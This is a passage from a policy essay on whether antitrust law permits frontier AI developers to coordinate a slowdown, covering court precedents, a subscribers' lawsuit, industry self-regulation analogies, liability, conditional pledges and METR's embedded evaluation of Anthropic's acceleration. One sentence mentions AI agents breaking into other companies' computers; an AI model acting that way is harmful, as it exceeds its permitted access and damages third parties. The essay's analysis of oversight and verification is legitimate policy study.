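A few kinds of agreement, most famously price-fixing, are illegal per se, meaning they are illegal whatever justification the companies offer. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that agreements to limit output usually fall into this group too, and that a coordinated pause would look like one because rivals would be promising each other not to build or sell new models.

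Even under the rule of reason, a court may refuse to count safety as a benefit. The National Society of Professional Engineers had an ethics code that forbade members to compete for work on price. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless engineering that endangered the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defence as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." The Court held that the rule of reason concerns an agreement's effect on competition, so companies cannot use it to argue that competition itself is dangerous. It said that requests to exempt an industry should go to Congress.

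The engineers' argument is close to the one developers make about racing, but two differences might help the developers. The engineers banned price bids on every job, even simple ones, whereas a slowdown could cover only models that fail a safety test. AI could also do far more harm, which Felstead thinks might make a court more charitable. The narrower scope seems more useful to the developers, because the Court's reasoning did not depend on how many people bad engineering might kill.

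Developers could also argue that customers want safe models but cannot judge safety for themselves, so a common standard gives them a better product. That is a benefit to competition, but the argument would not cover the danger to people who are not customers, which is the main reason for wanting a slowdown.

### Cooperation that carries less risk

Developers can share safety research at fairly low legal risk, because sharing it doesn't require anyone to build less. A 1993 law limits damages to actual losses for joint research ventures that notify the government, though it generally does not protect agreements that restrict members' other research. Felstead wrote in Lawfare that collaboration may face more uncertainty when it requires access to unreleased models and proprietary safety research. Such access could also let a company see what its rival is about to sell.

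Setting standards together is common and usually lawful, but companies have abused it. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of the National Fire Protection Association with new members, who voted to keep a competing plastic product out of the association's safety code. The Supreme Court ruled against the steel side in 1988.

Competition law also allows rivals to lobby together. Since a 1961 case about railways that had campaigned against truckers, the Supreme Court has held that the Sherman Act does not cover joint requests for legislation, even selfish ones. Developers could therefore jointly ask Congress to limit the pace of AI development, even though agreeing on the same limit among themselves would risk breaking the law.

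Companies can also ask regulators to review a plan in advance. The Justice Department responds with a business review letter, which states whether it currently intends to sue, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gives advisory opinions. In 2014 the two agencies jointly told companies that sharing information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if the sharing was properly designed.

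The Biden administration withdrew the US antitrust agencies' general guidelines on collaboration at the end of its term, and the agencies asked for comments on possible new guidance in February 2026, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). The International Center for Law & Economics wants to restore a safe harbour for collaborations with a combined market share of up to 20%, and to add one of up to 25% for joint research. The leading AI developers' combined share is probably too high to qualify for either.

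Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2026) asked the agencies to keep treating exchanges of future output and innovation plans as "highly suspect". That would make it risky for developers to compare training schedules, even for safety reasons. The firm owns shares in companies that a slowdown might hold back, but many competition lawyers with no such stake would agree with its position.

### A testing standard, a delay and a cap

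Suppose the four biggest developers agree to run the same tests for dangerous abilities and publish the results. Each still decides what to release, when and at what price. A court would probably apply the rule of reason, and the companies could argue that buyers gain from results they can compare. The agreement would be legally riskier if smaller rivals could not afford the tests, or if it barred companies from selling models that failed.

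Now suppose the four agree to wait 60 days before releasing any new model. Customers would get every model two months late, and the delay would be the purpose of the agreement, not a side effect. A court could well find the agreement illegal per se.

A delay that depends on test results might face less risk under competition law. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once they meet defined safety thresholds. The legal risk is low if each developer decides for itself whether to pause, but much higher if they all sign a contract to do so. Each could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, although one company's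 failed test would still delay another company's product.

An agreed cap on training, such as a limit on perplexity, would probably be the hardest kind of slowdown to defend. Unlike a 60-day delay, it could hold products back indefinitely, and it would restrict the main thing on which developers compete. Developers would also have to reveal how close they were to the cap. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their perplexity figures, which is safer than exchanging them privately because customers can see them too. If the cap lifted for any developer that proved its safeguards adequate, as OpenAI proposes, it would look more like a safety standard and less like a limit on output.

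Enforcing any of these agreements adds to the legal risk. George Stigler argued in 1964 that cartels depend on members being able to detect secret price cuts. Pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model similarly depends on seeing a rival speed up. Felstead notes that the commitments, monitoring and penalties that would make a pause work would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

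### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want to represent paid subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through the essay and the other leaders' replies the same day, and that subscribers will get less for their money as a result. They trace the coordination to the July letter from AI company employees. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint is built from the companies' own public statements.

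The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also acknowledges the danger of AI, which he said "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies controlled its safety.

To win, the plaintiffs must first prove an agreement. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and that similar behaviour alone is not enough. A 1939 case may help the plaintiffs. A cinema operator sent eight film distributors letters that named all eight and demanded the same restrictions from each. The Court inferred a conspiracy because the distributors knew the plan needed joint action and went along with it. But the distributors had changed their terms of business, whereas Amodei's rivals only endorsed the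 direction of an essay. By the end of November the companies were publicly disagreeing about what the limits should be.

The plaintiffs must also show that any agreement harmed them and, unless the court treats it as illegal per se, that it unreasonably restrained competition. That will be difficult, because the companies' models kept improving. METR's finding that Anthropic had sped up would help the company's lawyers. OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra soon after the suit began, but for its own safety reasons.

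A California federal judge dismissed the antitrust claim in a case that ChatGPT users had brought over Microsoft's cloud deal with OpenAI, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. That claim rested on a different theory, so its dismissal is only a loose guide to how the slowdown suit will fare. As of early December, the latest reported stage of the slowdown suit was the complaint. Even if the suit fails, it gives company lawyers a reason to tell executives to say less to one another about the pace of development.

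### The dispute over a waiver

Amodei had anticipated the legal problem in his September essay, where he asked the government to mediate talks between developers or at least allow them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. By 15 September OpenAI was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

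Yet *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that OpenAI also wanted Congress to clarify whether a coordinated slowdown could violate antitrust law. Altman and Amodei disagree less than they seem to. Developers can start sharing research and agreeing on tests without a waiver, but they would probably need legal protection to agree on a limit to how fast they develop AI.

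Officials in Washington were unreceptive. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that companies had approached Congress and regulators about a "broad exemption", which went beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request "a ruse" and suggested how to structure safety talks without an exemption.

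A company that wants a shared limit can ask the government to impose one or to let rivals agree on one, and the two requests are compatible. A developer trapped in a race might well make both, and so might a would-be cartel. Ferguson's suspicion is understandable, but the requests are poor evidence of motive.

The antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed an antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that agencies lack the expertise to weigh safety against competition, and that the *Professional Engineers* decision may forbid them to do so. This expert still wanted guidance, because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can rewrite a law. A third wanted the government to regulate AI directly. At least one was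 open to an exemption, fearing a slippery slope if companies coordinated without clear rules.

Guidance would protect the companies less than an exemption could. A business review letter describes only what the Justice Department intends to do, so customers and state attorneys general could still sue. That risk is small for a testing standard, which the companies could probably defend in court, but large for a cap on training. Informal approval from officials would not protect them either. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, although they argued that officials had known and approved. The White House accord therefore gives its signatories no immunity, though it carries little antitrust risk as long as they use their meetings only to set safety standards.

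### A real barrier or a convenient excuse

Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers can do more joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. The Sherman Act does not stop a developer from slowing down alone, hosting embedded evaluators, publishing its test results or lobbying for a binding limit.

Developers could slow down at the same time without an agreement. American law generally lets rivals watch one another and act alike, as long as each decides for itself. The pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model works this way. If Anthropic slowed down publicly and OpenAI then chose to follow, neither would necessarily need a waiver. But they would have to be careful about inviting each other to slow down. In 2006 the FTC took action against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had used a call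 with investors to signal how a price war might end.

Competition law may prohibit the joint slowdown Anthropic wants, but it allows a company to slow down alone. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic will not slow frontier AI development on its own.

The legal barrier to a formal agreement is real, but a rough calculation suggests that it is smaller than the commercial one. Suppose a court found that an agreed 90-day delay had cost Anthropic's customers 5% of what they paid in that quarter. With third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, their loss would be $850 million, and triple damages would come to $2.55 billion. A plaintiff can also make one member of a conspiracy pay for the harm done by all of them, so the damages could be several times higher. They would probably still be well below the $41 billion in share value that a shared 90-day delay might cost Anthropic's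 investors, so they should not deter a company willing to accept that loss.

A developer's lawyers might still advise against the agreement. Felstead stresses that the developer could spend years in court even if it eventually won. Executives who make illegal agreements can also go to prison, though prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for secret price-fixing and similar schemes. If Congress required developers to stop at certain thresholds, most of the problem would disappear, because they would be obeying a law rather than conspiring with each other.

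A developer that really feels held back by antitrust law could submit its proposed agreement to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. A refusal would strengthen its case for asking Congress to act. If it keeps citing the law but never submits a proposal, critics will have good reason to suspect that it finds the obstacle convenient.

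## Arrangements that make restraint pay

Even if competition law allows a shared limit, it will fail if each developer earns more by breaking it. Three older industries faced a similar problem. American nuclear operators handled it fairly well, but chemical makers mostly did not. The leading maker of ozone-destroying gases accepted limits once it expected to sell the replacements.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

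On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the cleanup cost about $1 billion, and the undamaged reactor next door stayed shut until 1985. Other operators saw that the public and the regulator would judge them all by the worst plant. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year, and every company that ran an American reactor joined.

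INPO sends teams of engineers, some on loan from other companies, to inspect each plant about every two years. It kept the plants' grades from the public but announced them to the industry's chief executives at a yearly meeting, according to *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) by the political scientist Joseph Rees. Each executive learned in front of the others how his plants had done. The operators' joint insurer also charged more for plants with poor grades.

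Peer pressure from INPO had little effect on the Peach Bottom plant, despite years of criticism. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO had more influence once the government had shown that it would shut a plant.

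American reactors produced 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. INPO was only partly responsible, because the commission also tightened its rules, but the figures help explain why owners cooperated, since a reactor that runs without trouble earns more. Federal law gave owners another reason to watch one another. If an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all other reactors must contribute, now up to about $166 million per reactor.

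AI developers also share the blame for one another's accidents. The Hugging Face breach was OpenAI's, but it led to calls for limits on all developers. However, most utilities in the 1980s sold power in separate territories and lost nothing by teaching one another. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a version of INPO for offshore drilling, and noted that because oil companies compete, they would worry more about their secrets. AI developers have even more secrets to protect. A safer reactor also earned its owner more, whereas an AI developer that slows down usually earns less. An AI version of INPO could probably stop agents from breaking into other companies' computers, which is bad for business anyway, but holding back a profitable model would be much harder.

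### Chemical makers without sanctions

In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. At the end of the decade the American chemical makers' trade association introduced Responsible Care, a programme with six codes covering 106 management practices. All members had to take part, but the association did not at first require outside inspections and had not expelled anyone for falling short.

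Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the toxic emissions that plants reported to the government. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in their line of business, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox's explanation was that a company could benefit from the programme's good name without doing the work.

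In two later papers, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants, but cut its accidents by about 69%. Accidents are expensive for a plant's owner, whereas pollution mostly harms other people, so the programme seems to have worked where companies already had a selfish reason to improve.

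The White House accord, like Responsible Care, has no penalties, and companies were photographed with the president whether their safety records were good or poor. But the accord has only six signatories, who can watch one another more easily than the chemical association's nearly 200 members could. It also calls for outside auditors from the start, whereas the chemical association added outside certification later.

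### DuPont and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were dangerous, but for a decade it opposed further limits. It also cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new American rules looked unlikely. In September 1986 DuPont endorsed international limits. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which was to halve CFC use by the end of the century.

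*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains DuPont's change of position. CFCs were a cheap commodity that made up only about 2% of DuPont's sales. The substitutes would cost several times as much, so few customers would buy them while CFCs stayed legal. A treaty would create a market for the substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to supply. It would also bind DuPont's European rivals, which a US law would not.

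Scientific evidence also mattered. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chief executive told senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month a panel led by NASA reported that ozone had thinned over the Northern Hemisphere, and within days DuPont promised to stop making CFCs. The prospect of selling substitutes probably made the evidence easier to accept, but it doesn't explain why the company changed its position that month.

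AI has no obvious equivalent of the CFC substitutes. A rule that required strong safeguards would help companies that had already built them, much as the treaty helped DuPont, and would draw accusations of regulatory capture for the same reason. Under a limit on the pace of development, every developer would still sell the same product, but it would improve more slowly. DuPont also risked only 2% of its sales, whereas more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. The CFC case is therefore a better precedent for safety standards than for a slowdown.

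### A law that binds every frontier developer

A law changes the most basic incentive, which is to profit by racing while others hold back. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, is more hopeful about regulation within one country than about treaties, because national governments already exist to solve such problems. He would make it illegal for a company to proceed with dangerous development until a neutral third party certified that it had met clear standards. The company's safety argument would have to be at least as detailed as those required for nuclear power or commercial flight.

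The penalty has to be large relative to the gain from breaking the rules. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. By the rough estimate used earlier, losing a tenth of future profits to rivals would cost Anthropic $175 billion, and a rival that broke the rules might gain a similar amount. No ordinary fine would deter a company from pursuing a gain that large. A law that lets the government block a release or stop a training run takes away the gain itself, as the closure of Peach Bottom did.

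Sacks, Andreessen Horowitz and probably Nvidia would oppose such a law, as would shareholders who bought for growth. Testing would be a small burden for leading developers, but everyone would wait longer for useful products, including medical ones. The law could fail if Congress chose a measure that companies can game, or if foreign developers took the lead.

It could also give officials too much power. The Trump administration labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of its models. A government that could block any model might use that power to punish a company it disliked. Carlsmith has a similar worry, because many ways of restraining AI concentrate power. Requiring officials to publish reasons for each decision, and allowing a quick appeal to a court, would reduce the danger.

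### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer pay for harm to people who never bought its product. Amodei wants responsibility divided according to fault, and says that obeying an AI safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability alone is not enough, because "the incentives do not line up."

The main problem is that a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a model had a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the equivalent of a million deaths valued at $10 million each. The expected harm would be $100 billion. Anthropic, worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, could lose at most that much, so its expected loss would be at most $17.5 billion. It would have a financial reason to take into account only about a sixth of the expected harm, and a start-up worth $1 billion would have reason to take into account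 only a ten-thousandth.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a partial answer in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts could award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes. If a breach did $10 million of damage but had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $10 trillion, the developer would owe up to $10 billion, which it could pay. But juries would have to estimate that chance, and their guesses could vary widely.

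Compulsory insurance would make companies pay for risk in advance, and insurers could charge careless developers more. But reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, hold only around $700 billion of capital worldwide to cover every kind of disaster. A $10 trillion loss would be about 14 times that amount. Insurers also have little experience to base prices on. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and two other American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies.

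A policy small enough for insurers to sell would have little influence on a large developer. If Anthropic had to buy $10 billion of cover and the insurer put the chance of a total loss at 1% a year, a fair premium would be $100 million, about 0.15% of its revenue. A bad audit that doubled the premium would cost the company less than a day's revenue.

Nuclear power had the same shortage of insurance. In 1957 private insurers could offer only $60 million of coverage, so Congress capped operators' liability and promised government money above that amount. A later rule, which makes every operator contribute after an accident at any plant, is a better model for AI. If four frontier developers each owed $25 billion after a catastrophe at any of them, each would have a strong reason to want inspectors at the other three. But careful companies would object to paying for careless ones, start-ups could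 not afford to join, and the combined $100 billion would be far too little for the worst cases.

### Promises that take effect when enough rivals join

A developer can promise to slow down if and only if a stated number of rivals do the same. The Montreal Protocol worked this way. It took effect only once at least 11 parties had ratified it and together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's CFC use.

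Suppose three firms share a market worth 100, and a catastrophe would leave them all with nothing. If one firm races alone, it gets 60 and the others get 20 each. If two race, they get 45 each and the third gets 10. If all three race or none does, they share the market equally. The shares and risks are invented, though the risks are in the range Carlsmith uses for a race between two countries.

| Firms racing | Chance of catastrophe | Each racing firm expects | Each slowing firm expects |
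|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | – | 30 |
| One | 40% | 36 | 12 |
| Two | 50% | 22.5 | 5 |
| Three | 60% | 13.3 | – |

Each firm does better by racing whatever the others do, so all three race and each expects 13.3. Suppose each firm can instead sign a pledge to slow down that binds only if all three sign. If the other two have signed, a firm gets 30 by signing, rather than the 13.3 it would get if it refused and the pledge lapsed. If either of the others has not signed, signing changes nothing, so no firm can lose by signing.

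A pledge that needs only two signatures works badly here. If A and B have signed, C earns 36 by staying out and 30 by joining. With C outside, A and B would expect 12 each, less than the 13.3 they get when everyone races, so they wouldn't sign either. A penalty of more than 6 for staying out would make C prefer to join. The Montreal Protocol likewise penalized staying out by requiring members to stop importing CFCs from countries outside it.

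Requiring everyone to join gives each firm a veto. If C thought the risk was 5% whether or not firms raced, and expected to win half the market in a race, it would value racing at 47.5 and the pledge at 31.7. It would refuse to join, and A and B would then be free to race. A firm that doesn't believe in the danger would not be won over by a pledge that only reassures firms afraid of holding back alone.

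Carlsmith thinks the real situation may be easier than a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, each player does best by cooperating as long as the others do. The example becomes a stag hunt if the firms care about more than profit. If a firm counted a catastrophe as an extra loss of more than 20, the 30 percentage points of risk added by racing alone would outweigh the 6 it gained. It would then keep the pledge even without a penalty for breaking it.

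Developers give up nothing until the pledge takes effect. But a developer that is catching up would oppose a threshold that kept it behind. Customers might also sue, since a private pact to slow down could break competition law. A company could also set a condition that it knew rivals would never meet, and take credit for being willing to slow down. Anthropic's current policy does not rule this out, because it does not specify how many rivals must meet its recommendations. Above all, the pledge works only if each firm can tell whether the others are slowing down.

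### What METR saw at Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are supposed to provide that information, and they make cheating less attractive by raising the chance of getting caught. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving METR employee-like access. It also named the nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and said that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine.

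Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). It can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove certain categories of information, and it decides what belongs in those categories. Examples include customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' design, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

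These terms are better than the previous ones. When *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed an earlier document, Anthropic had the right to block publication of the review entirely, although it removed nothing. Redactions also mattered little in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

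Such arrangements mattered a great deal in November, when METR reported on how fast Anthropic was advancing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the work, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on tests, computing and staffing.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate from test scores alone was 1.9 times, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

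Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence could help rivals speed up, so readers can't check most of the report's reasoning. METR listed the kinds of evidence it had seen, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, but could not disclose the contents.

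Anthropic refused a British parliamentary committee's request for the full report. Pip White (2026), its head for the UK and Ireland, wrote on 4 December that the information was highly commercially sensitive, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and suggested that Congress subpoena the full report.

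The stated reason for the redactions is a good one, since publishing a recipe for faster progress would speed up the race that Anthropic says it wants to slow. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and nobody outside can tell how many were necessary for safety. An evaluator's findings are more persuasive when they go against the company, as METR's did here. Anthropic told the public in its August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

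### How to confirm a limit and keep the recipe secret

METR's question was unusually hard to answer because the rate of progress depends on which tests an evaluator counts and how it counts them. Other reasonable choices gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one. If a law had capped progress at twice the old rate, METR could not have said with confidence whether Anthropic was breaking it.

Other limits are easier to check because compliance depends on a fact. If a company had to wait 60 days before using a new model to help build the next, the evaluator could use access records to confirm when training ended and when researchers first used the model for that work. To check a limit on perplexity, the evaluator could run the model on text the company had never seen. In either case, the evaluator would publish the rule, how it checked compliance and whether the company complied, without revealing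 how the company had built the model.

Companies could still hand over false or incomplete records. One safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the code, but nobody can work out the file from the code. A developer could publish a hash of its training records every day, and an evaluator could later check that the records it received had not been changed since. This would not expose a training run that the company never recorded.

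Special chips could help with that. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, describe a secure processor attached to each AI chip that would let others verify what the chip has done. A company could prove that it had stayed under a computing limit without disclosing its data or methods. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished chips. If they tested one in a thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch with 1,000 compromised devices. Chips with these processors would take years to spread, and governments would need to keep track of existing chips.

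Some judgements, such as whether safeguards are adequate, cannot be expressed as a date or a number. For these, a second evaluator with the same access could repeat the work without sharing its findings with the first, and the public could see whether their conclusions matched. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, quoted by EconoTimes, warns that inconsistent evaluation methods make results hard to compare, so the two would need to agree on a method beforehand.

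Evaluators need protection from the company they examine. Bot Mutiny reports that halfway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) considers METR too dependent on the company to serve as a check at all. Amodei compares evaluators to bank supervisors, but American bank examiners work for public agencies that a bank can't dismiss. A law could require all frontier developers to pay into a common fund, let an agency assign the evaluators, and give that agency the final decision on redactions.

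Twenty evaluators at each of four developers, at $500,000 a year each, would cost $40 million a year, which is affordable given that Anthropic alone gave that much to Public First Action in 2026. Developers would object more strongly to the risk of leaks, and they would have some reason to. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that knew the secrets of four companies would be a more valuable target than any one of those companies. Using a separate team at each company and keeping its records on site would limit the damage from a breach.

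Evaluators could also report too late. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer that hides its progress gains from cheating if rivals take too long to discover it, and METR published its findings twelve weeks after it started work. An evaluator checking a 60-day wait would have to see access records as they are created and warn the other developers within days. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose ways for governments to fund evaluators and protect their access and independence by 15 December. If the proposal gives someone else the final decision on redactions, Anthropic will give up a power that now protects its lead.
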